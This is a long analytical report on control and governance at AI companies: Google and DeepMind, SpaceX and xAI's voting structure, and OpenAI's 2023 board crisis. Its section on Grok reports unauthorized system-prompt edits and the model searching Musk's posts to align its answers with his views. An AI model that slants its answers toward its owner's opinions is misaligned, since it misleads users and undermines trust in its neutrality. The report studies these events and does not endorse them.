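Brin came back to work at Google after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had brought both founders into meetings about the company's response. That July, The Wall Street Journal reported that Brin was in the office three or four days a week, working with researchers on Gemini, and had become involved in hiring. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, published in December 2023, listed him as a contributor.

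Alphabet describes him as a co-founder and director and does not include him among its executive officers. Neither his board seat nor his 25.3% of the votes lets him give employees orders, so formally he can direct the Gemini team only as far as Pichai and the lab's managers allow.

In February 2025, according to The New York Times, Brin told the Gemini staff in a memo that working 60 hours a week was most productive and recommended that they come to the office at least every weekday. Google's official policy still required three days a week. Staff could treat the memo as advice, but ambitious engineers might hesitate to ignore it because Brin has a quarter of Alphabet's votes.

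In May, Brin said on the *All-In* podcast that an internal rule had barred Google's engineers from using Gemini to write code. He argued with the people responsible, then asked Pichai to deal with them. The company eventually dropped the rule, though Brin said this took a surprisingly long time.

Brin's influence seems to rest mainly on informal standing, because he co-founded the company, he understands the work, and the chief executive takes his calls. His votes strengthen that influence, since everyone involved knows that he and Page could replace the board. The public evidence concerns working hours, hiring and coding tools, and it does not show whether staff would follow him if he asked for something improper. An informal request could be more dangerous than a formal order in one respect, because it may leave no record for the board to find.

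### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. The founders worried about what a single company might do with very powerful AI. As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

Google never published the ethics board's membership. Hal Hodson reported in 2019, in The Economist's magazine *1843*, that a confidential agreement gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most intellectual work) that DeepMind created. His account relied on an unnamed source. If it is accurate, the promise DeepMind's founders had won would apply only once somebody decided that the lab had created such AI, and did not cover the ordinary use of its research before then.

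When Google reorganized itself under Alphabet in 2015, DeepMind's founders saw a chance to make it a more independent company within the new group. They later planned a "global interest company", which would work for the benefit of society and have its own board. In 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they intended to separate from Google, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021.

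One of their proposals was to adopt a legal structure that nonprofits use. In Britain, this is often a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The members usually choose the directors, so the change could have ended Google's power over DeepMind's board unless Google controlled the membership. DeepMind would still have needed money and computers. It was making large losses, and in 2019 its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

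Google ended the talks in April 2021. A council of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work, a role that DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders to fill. In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Hassabis gained a much larger staff and more say over Google's products, but his lab was now more closely tied to the rest of the company.

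Hassabis cannot overrule Alphabet because Alphabet owns all of DeepMind and can choose the directors of DeepMind's legal entities. Under British company law, shareholders can remove a director with a simple majority of votes and rewrite the company's internal rules with three quarters. Alphabet has all the votes, so it can do both at any time. Its minority stake in Anthropic gives it no such power.

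A parent company can also bypass a subsidiary's directors by changing its budget, moving its staff or taking over its projects. In 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health team, and the outside panel DeepMind had set up to review the team's work ended. DeepMind's leaders could object to decisions like this or threaten to resign. That threat may be effective when rivals would pay them very highly, but it protects the lab only while they are willing to leave and Alphabet wants to keep them.

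The promise about military work was also fragile. In 2018, Google extended a version of it to the whole company by pledging not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. The terms of the 2014 sale are not public, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Alphabet could have enforced the original promise.

### What a contract did for Ben & Jerry's

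The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows what DeepMind might have gained from a stronger agreement. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect the brand and its social mission. Unilever could appoint only a small minority of the directors, and the others chose their own successors. The board could also sue Unilever for breaking the agreement. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and could choose the chief executive after consulting the board.

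The board used its right to sue in 2022, over Unilever's sale of the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel, and the two sides settled that December. In November 2024 it sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by blocking public statements in support of Palestinians. The chief executive, David Stever, later lost his job. The board alleged that Unilever had removed him because of his commitment to the social mission and without the required consultation. Unilever disputed the board's claims.

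In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had already said that the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, was no longer fit to serve, citing an audit of the brand's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. She rejected this as an attempt to discredit her. Magnum then introduced new governance rules, including a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which forced out Mittal and two other long-serving directors. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder of the brand, had resigned in September, saying it had lost its independence.

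The lawsuit was pending at the end of 2025, so no court had decided whether the parent companies broke the agreement. The board had won time, publicity and a settlement it could try to enforce, but its opponents had replaced the chief executive and changed who sat on the board.

A similar contract would have given DeepMind's founders more than they got, because an outside board could have taken Google to court. The contract would have worked best for slow decisions, such as a plan to sell the lab or abandon its safety commitments. If Alphabet ordered engineers to hand over a model, they could comply long before a judge heard the case, unless the board also controlled the lab's computers or could dismiss the person giving the order.

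## SpaceX and xAI: from private ownership to a founder-controlled listed company

Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in March 2023. It is now part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, where he is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. After SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, Musk held about 83% of the votes, compared with Mark Zuckerberg's 60.8% at Meta. SpaceX's charter also stops the board from dismissing Musk, while Meta's charter gives Zuckerberg no such protection.

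### What outsiders could learn about xAI

Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. The company had not announced the change. One of Musk's lawyers still called xAI a public benefit corporation in a May 2025 filing in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Dropping the status relaxed the duties of xAI's directors but did not change who chose the directors.

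A private American company can raise billions of dollars without publishing its accounts or a list of its shareholders. Outsiders could follow xAI through its own announcements, leaks from investors, court cases and permits for its data centers in Memphis. They could not reliably find out what share of the votes Musk held or how the directors made decisions.

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI paid in its own stock, valuing itself at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. An unnamed xAI investor told Reuters that Musk had informed investors of the deal without asking for their approval.

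SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, again with stock. Press reports of the deal documents valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, with each xAI share worth $75.46 and exchanged for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for the share sale, supports these terms. It reports that Tesla, Musk's car company, held 18.99 million SpaceX shares in May. Tesla had agreed in January to buy $2 billion of xAI stock, which would have converted to exactly that number at the reported price and ratio, after SpaceX's five-for-one share split.

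The same filing describes both mergers as transactions between companies "under common control." Under American accounting rules, this generally means that the same person held more than half the votes at both companies. Directors normally have to approve a merger, and shareholders often do too, but Musk could have replaced directors who objected and won a shareholder vote at either company. He did not say in his announcements who had negotiated for the other shareholders.

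The price mattered to those shareholders because if SpaceX overpaid for xAI, SpaceX's other owners would lose and xAI's owners would gain. Musk would profit from an inflated price only if he owned a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX, which outsiders could not check without xAI's shareholder list.

SpaceX filed confidentially for its public offering on 1 April 2026. Echo Wang reported on excerpts from the filing that month, giving investors their first look at the combined company's finances. The public filing on 20 May showed that the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. AI also accounted for $12.7 billion of capital spending that year, or 61% of the company's total, and its share rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026. Of SpaceX's three businesses, only Starlink, the satellite internet service, made an operating profit in 2025.

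### 83.4% of the votes

SpaceX's Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. The table takes holdings on 1 May 2026 from the June filing and adds the shares sold in the offering. SpaceX announced that the offering closed on 15 June and that the banks had bought all the extra shares their option allowed, bringing the total sold to 638,888,888.

| | Musk | All holders | Musk's portion |
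|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 849,494,440 | 7,571,396,888 | 11.2% |
| Class B shares | 5,219,053,075 | 5,602,790,410 | 93.2% |
| All shares | 6,068,547,515 | 13,174,187,298 | 46.1% |
| Votes | 53,040,025,190 | 63,599,300,988 | 83.4% |

Published figures for Musk's share of the votes range from about 79% to 85.1%, mainly because they count different shares of stock. The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported in April that he had about 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gave 85.1% of the votes in May.

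| Published figure | How to reproduce it from the share counts |
|---|---|
| About 79%, April 2026 | Before the offering, leaving out shares Musk has not yet earned |
| 85.1%, May filing | Before the offering, counting 350 million shares he can buy with options |
| 84.4%, June filing, ownership table | After the offering, counting the same options |
| 82.4%, June filing, cover | After the offering, without the options, using older share counts from 31 March |

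The banks used their full option, which lowers the cover figure to 82.3%. A blog post, orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), says the final prospectus, filed on 12 June, repeated both numbers. The more recent share counts give 83.4% because other holders converted some of their Class B shares to Class A during the spring. If Musk exercised all his options, he would have 84.3%.

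About a fifth of all the votes at SpaceX come from shares that Musk may never fully own. In early 2026 the board gave him 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which he can vote immediately. To earn 1 billion of them, he must stay employed while SpaceX reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. The rest depend on further market-value targets and on data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Even without the restricted shares, he would own about 40% of the company and have 79% of the votes.

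Selling more stock is unlikely to dilute Musk below half of the votes. Even if SpaceX issued every Class A share its charter currently authorizes, he would still have 57.6%. The board could also create preferred shares with voting rights, but Musk can choose the board.

### A board that cannot dismiss its chief executive

Class B shareholders elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up, or five of the current eight. All shareholders vote together to elect the other three. Musk has a majority in both votes, so he can choose the entire board. He can also remove directors by signing a written consent, without calling a meeting or giving notice.

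SpaceX's charter also names Musk in a provision that prevents anyone from removing him as chief executive, chairman or director without the approval of a majority of the Class B votes. He holds 93% of those votes. In the *Miami Herald*'s "SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control", Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School called the provision uncommon. He said controlling shareholders usually let the board decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and rely on their power to replace the board.

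Musk would remain in charge of SpaceX even if all seven of his fellow directors voted to dismiss him, whereas Meta's directors could remove Zuckerberg until he replaced them. SpaceX's directors could refuse to approve an acquisition or a budget, but Musk could then replace them.

The Class B rules would also let Musk keep control with a much smaller stake. As at Meta, Class B shares generally convert when sold, so his sales would shrink the class that elects most of the board. Other people hold about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk would need slightly more than 384 million, or about 2.9% of the company, for a majority of the class. Under an ordinary ten-vote structure, a founder needs more than 9.1%.

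Musk could sell every share he has already earned and still hold 77% of the remaining Class B votes and 46% of all votes through his 1.3 billion restricted shares. He would have to keep his job to earn those shares, but only a vote of the Class B holders could remove him.

Class B rights have no time limit. Class B shareholders keep electing most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Musk can transfer shares to family members without losing the extra votes, and the charter makes exceptions for some estate planning, so his control could pass to his heirs. At Alphabet, a founder's shares lose their extra votes after his death.

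Musk is also in a stronger position than Zuckerberg to change the rules. His 83% of the votes is enough to pass even amendments that need two thirds, and he can choose a board willing to propose them. Any change to the Class B shareholders' rights requires those shareholders' approval. Musk alone is therefore the smallest controlling group at SpaceX on all four questions about control.

SpaceX is a controlled company and, unlike Meta, has chosen to use some of the exemptions this status allows. Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm does extensive business with xAI, sits on the committee that recommends directors and sets executives' pay. The committee's chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, counts as independent but is also a longtime director of Tesla. Before the listing, Musk set the salary of Gwynne Shotwell, who is SpaceX's president and a member of the board that oversees him.

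### The pension funds' objections

In May 2026 the overseers of several large funds wrote to SpaceX about its voting structure. They argued that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself, Fortune (2026) reported. They also objected to the exemptions for controlled companies, because Musk would already hold the top executive posts and chair the board.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, sent its own letter on 9 June objecting to both the ten-vote shares and the rule that lets Class B shareholders elect most of the board (CII, 2026). That rule would let Musk keep choosing most of the directors even if he sold most of his stock.

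SpaceX answered the general concern in its filing by arguing that its takeover defenses discourage coercive or inadequate bids and encourage potential buyers to negotiate with the board, which could improve the terms. It also said that Musk's large stake gives him a financial reason to help SpaceX succeed and that the company depends heavily on his leadership.

The threat of a takeover does little to justify the rule on dismissing Musk. He holds 83% of the votes, so he can already block any bidder. The rule would matter most after he had sold much of his stake, when he would have less financial reason to look after the company.

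SpaceX's better defense is that investors knew the terms. The filing warned them plainly that Musk would control the board, and they still bought about $86 billion of stock at $135 a share. Someone who wants to invest in a Mars colony may well prefer a founder whom impatient shareholders cannot fire. But funds that track a stock index have little choice but to buy a company once it joins the index, and people outside the company who could be harmed by misuse of its AI never agreed to the terms.

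Shareholders can sell, but they have few ways to intervene. SpaceX's rules, which rely on recent Texas company law, require 3% of the shares to submit most shareholder proposals. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price.

### Moving chips and money between companies

Control matters here if it lets Musk use one company's assets for another company or for himself. Several cases from before the listing are documented.

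In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal emails at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. According to a December 2023 memo, Musk was putting X ahead of Tesla by redirecting 12,000 H100 processors from Tesla to X. In return, Tesla would get chips that X had ordered for later delivery. CNBC reported that the redirected chips went to X and xAI, and estimated that the change delayed the delivery of more than $500 million worth of processors to Tesla by months.

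Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips, so they would have sat in a warehouse. If so, the swap may have done Tesla little harm, but he was deciding for both the company that gave up the chips and the company that received them. No public record shows that Tesla's directors approved the swap beforehand. They could have stopped him, since he did not have a majority of Tesla's votes, but only if they knew about it. Tesla shareholders sued him that month, accusing him of diverting the company's talent and resources to xAI.

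SpaceX's cash has also been useful to Musk. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that SpaceX lent him $1 billion in October 2022, the month he bought Twitter, and that he repaid it with interest in November. In July 2025 the Journal reported that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI as part of a $5 billion share sale.

SpaceX's directors could have refused both the loan and the investment, but Musk controlled the company's votes and could have replaced them. How closely they examined either deal isn't publicly known. SpaceX may have had sound commercial reasons to invest in AI, and its shareholders now own all of xAI. Even so, while SpaceX was private, its money went to another company that Musk controlled, without any public vote or filing at the time.

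The listing has made such dealings easier to see. According to SpaceX, xAI bought goods and services worth $506 million from Tesla in 2025 and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026, mostly large batteries. SpaceX says its own agreements with Tesla were on terms at least as good as outsiders would get, but it does not say this about xAI's larger purchases.

The biggest disclosed commitments are to Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm that Gracias founded and runs. Under three leases, an xAI subsidiary will pay Valor about $20.2 billion for computing equipment, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's funds own about 6.7% of SpaceX's Class A shares. The payments do not prove favoritism, since a company short of cash can have good reasons to lease its computers, but they mean that Gracias, one of the directors who would have to stand up to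 Musk, runs a firm that earns billions from Musk's AI business.

SpaceX's audit committee must now approve most new deals with directors, executives and large shareholders. Its first two members, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson, count as independent. However, the policy pre-approves certain deals, and the committee can judge only what is brought to it. A decision to give one team's computers to another may not involve any contract, so it may never reach the committee.

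Musk can also steer new business away from SpaceX. The charter lets him own companies that compete with SpaceX, and the company gives up its claim to many opportunities that come to him or other directors. If he heard about a promising AI startup, for example, he could often buy it himself or take it to Tesla.

Musk's control of SpaceX's computers now also affects a competitor. Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios.

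### Who changed Grok's instructions

An AI company can change its chatbot's political answers within minutes by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The edit can affect every user at once. Grok also answers questions publicly on X, so a small change can reach a very large audience.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without asking colleagues. xAI removed the instruction after users complained. By his account, one employee was able to change the prompt without a colleague's review, which could have stopped the change.

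On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and altered Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, but it did not name the person. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims, but no public evidence shows that he ordered the change.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, tightening its review process and promising round-the-clock monitoring. Publication lets outsiders notice some changes, but only after they have taken effect. It also depends on xAI publishing the prompt it actually uses.

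Musk's own involvement was clearer that summer. In June he complained that Grok was repeating the views of established news organizations and said he was working on it. xAI then instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 8 July the chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a software update that, for about 16 hours, had led Grok to imitate extremist posts by users. Musk had publicly called for a change of direction, but there is no sign that he wanted those posts.

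Two days later, according to The New York Times, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok's answer was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, which Musk has warned about for years. The Times put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that by 11 July its answers to more than half had moved to the right.

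The change to Grok's answer about Western civilization is the clearest public evidence of Musk's command over the model. He objected to Grok's original answer, and within a day it was replaced with one closer to his view. He did not need a shareholder vote or, as far as outsiders know, a board decision. If the engineers who edited the instructions had refused, he could have asked someone else.

Grok sometimes followed Musk's views without any known order to do so. Grok 4, released the same week, searched for his posts on X before answering some questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Simon Willison, a programmer who reproduced the searches, found no instruction in the system prompt that would explain them. He suspected that the model ran them because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt to discourage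 the searches. If this explanation is right, nobody had to approve the bias, and a board looking for improper orders would have found none behind it.

Musk had no public shareholders to answer to at xAI in 2025. He now has many at SpaceX, but they could not have stopped any of these changes. SpaceX's directors could ask him for an explanation or order an outside review of Grok, unless he removed them first.

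### Tesla, where Musk wanted 25%

Tesla has one class of stock with one vote per share, and its shareholders can outvote Musk. In January 2024, when he owned about 13%, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He said that share would give him strong influence but still let other shareholders overrule him, and that without it he would prefer to build such products outside Tesla.

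The threat was credible because Musk already controlled xAI and could take his best ideas there. This gave him bargaining power at Tesla beyond his votes, even though the two companies had different shareholders.

A 25% stake would also give Musk more than a quarter of the votes cast if some shareholders didn't vote. If holders of three quarters of the shares voted in an election, he would cast a third of the votes and need only a quarter of the rest to win.

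In September 2025 Tesla's board proposed a pay plan that could give Musk up to about 424 million more shares, roughly 12% of the company. Shareholders approved it that November with more than 75% of the vote, while litigation over an earlier pay package continued. His stake in Tesla was about 20% that month, according to SpaceX. Musk gains the new votes gradually as Tesla meets its targets, the highest of which is a market value of $8.5 trillion, whereas at SpaceX he could vote his restricted shares at once.

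Tesla's shareholders also voted on whether the company should invest in xAI. The vote was advisory. More votes were in favor than against, but so many shareholders abstained that the proposal fell short of a majority under Tesla's counting rules. Tesla's board still agreed to a $2 billion investment in January 2026.

Musk thus got much of what he wanted at Tesla without a majority, but he had to ask for the extra shares, campaign for them publicly and win over other investors. Tesla's shareholders could have rejected the pay plan, and its directors could still dismiss him without his consent.

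## OpenAI in November 2023: a board that dismissed its chief executive and lost

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held no equity in the company and had one of the board's six votes when four other directors dismissed him on 17 November 2023. He returned to the job within five days, and three of the four lost their seats. Altman did not have the protection from dismissal that Elon Musk's own votes give him at SpaceX. His power over OpenAI must therefore have come from something other than equity or board votes.

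### A nonprofit board above the investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit to raise money for staff and computers. The company capped what investors could earn. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Fortune (2023) described the cap as a way to restrain investors' profit motive.

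The nonprofit's board had full legal control of the group. Investors and employees had signed an agreement accepting that this board would run the company for the nonprofit's charitable purposes. Microsoft, which had committed about $10 billion in cash and computing credits, owned a minority stake but had no board seat and no shareholder votes. The Information (2024) reported that some senior Microsoft executives had for years favored making OpenAI a full for-profit company, which could have given Microsoft a board seat and shareholder votes.

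A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors, so OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. A majority could dismiss the chief executive, and could also remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Altman ran the company day to day but could not replace the directors who supervised him. Fortune (2024) reported that he had declined equity on the grounds that he was already rich enough. The independent directors held no equity either.

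Altman presented the board's power to fire him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quoted the remark after the board had tried to fire him.

### Sutskever's vote

Three directors left during 2023, which cut the board from nine members to six. Three of the remaining seats belonged to Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was both OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the independent directors needed Sutskever's vote.

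Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Musk, that removal had not seemed feasible until the departures left a board whose majority was not "obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). At the independent directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to them in a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut down the discussions.

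The majority was fragile. Toner had published an article in October that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Sutskever had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Without her, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats.

### Friday to Tuesday

The board told Altman on a video call on Friday 17 November that it was dismissing him, minutes before it did so. In its public statement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had made it harder for it to do its job. It gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

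Brockman quit that day. Three senior researchers also left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to a report cited in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Sutskever testified that the directors meanwhile held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting those leaders in charge. He did not know which side had suggested the merger. He opposed it, but the other directors were more receptive, and he recalled that Toner was the most receptive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Press reports at the time said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had turned the board down.

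By Sunday Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal, which left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the only directors who had not changed sides. Their legal power was the same as on Friday. As three of the four remaining directors, they could outvote Sutskever, keep Shear in the job and ignore the letter, which had no legal force. But on Tuesday they agreed to take Altman back.

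### The letter and the share sale

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Earlier reports gave lower numbers because people were still signing. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They threatened to leave soon, possibly for Microsoft, unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

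They could have left easily. According to the letter, Gulf News reported, Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI with computing power. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk, and Bloomberg reported that some investors were considering writing their OpenAI stakes down to zero. Plans for the sale resumed after Altman returned.

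An employee who expected most colleagues to leave had a reason to sign the letter regardless of her opinion of Altman, because her shares might be worth little after they left. Each new signature strengthened that reason for those who had not yet signed. Signing carried little risk, since it did not legally oblige anyone to resign.

Some employees signed for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart, according to a report carried by Sarkari Forms. Murati also signed, although she had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. The 97% figure therefore measures how many people wanted OpenAI to survive the crisis intact, and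 is higher than the share who trusted Altman.

Nobody had to carry out the threat, so outsiders cannot know how many would have left.

### The terms of Altman's return

Altman had demanded that every director who voted against him resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an independent review.

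Altman and Taylor said in messages to staff, which OpenAI published, that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board. Microsoft gave up the seat eight months later, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft steps back from OpenAI board, will no longer hold observer seat*.

On paper, the nonprofit board kept all its powers after the crisis until October 2025, when OpenAI adopted a structure in which a foundation appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation.

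### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had expected the dismissal to ease management problems, but it had rushed, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The new board expressed full confidence in him and returned him to his board seat.

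WilmerHale's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers and business partners. These exclusions do not cover what Altman told the directors themselves, which was the board's stated complaint. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, but the summary does not settle whether Altman had misled anyone.

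OpenAI did not publish a full report on the investigation, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved in the review disputed this. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

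### What the former directors said under oath

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, including his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by him and provided screenshots.

Much more about the dismissal came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Jurors heard that the board had dismissed Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that she was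 not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley said that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

Murati's testimony matters more because she had worked closely with Altman and helped bring him back. She said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). When asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so."

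Sutskever's deposition damaged both Altman and the old board. He stood by his earlier view of Altman, but admitted he had accepted several accusations from Murati without asking the people involved. When a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him to ask them. He also called the removal process rushed and the board inexperienced. Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI, worth about $5 billion in November 2025 according to Republic World, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman is more credible because, unlike his criticism of the old board, it went against those interests.

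The trial also covered an older fight over control. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk presented himself as the defender of the nonprofit mission. His side's most damaging evidence against OpenAI was a November 2017 journal entry, described in The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In it, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim commitment to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later.

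Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to order $150 billion in damages for the nonprofit. One issue was whether their early communications with him had created a charitable trust, which they would have broken by restructuring OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*. The jurors did not weigh the merits of the case, so the verdict did not establish whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises or whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

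### Why the board lost

Many observers concluded that a formal power to dismiss a chief executive means little when the staff, money and computers can go elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord, answering Altman's remark about the board, told Guest and Meaker that "they couldn't fire him." Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in a letter to California's attorney general that the directors seemed to have lost their seats for trying to supervise the company, which suggested that the nonprofit was subordinate to the business it was supposed to control. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) drew a similar lesson about oversight of AI companies generally.

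The best evidence for this view is that the holdouts gave up while they still had every legal power they needed. They could have kept control of the nonprofit, but its company might then have lost its investors' support and most of its staff, with its main product team going to Microsoft, which supplied its computers.

But the board also made this outcome more likely. It dismissed Altman without a successor who would support the decision, and Murati turned against it within two days. It told the staff almost nothing, and an internal memo said the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Microsoft's board, by contrast, keeps a plan for replacing its chief executive in an emergency.

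Better preparation would also have carried risks. If the directors had questioned more executives, Altman might have found out and organized against them before they voted. If they had published their evidence, they might have exposed Murati as its source. They could have consulted Microsoft in advance, but a board that needs the approval of an investor with no votes has less power than its rules give it. Poor preparation probably explains why the board lost so quickly, but it is less clear that a well-prepared board would have won.

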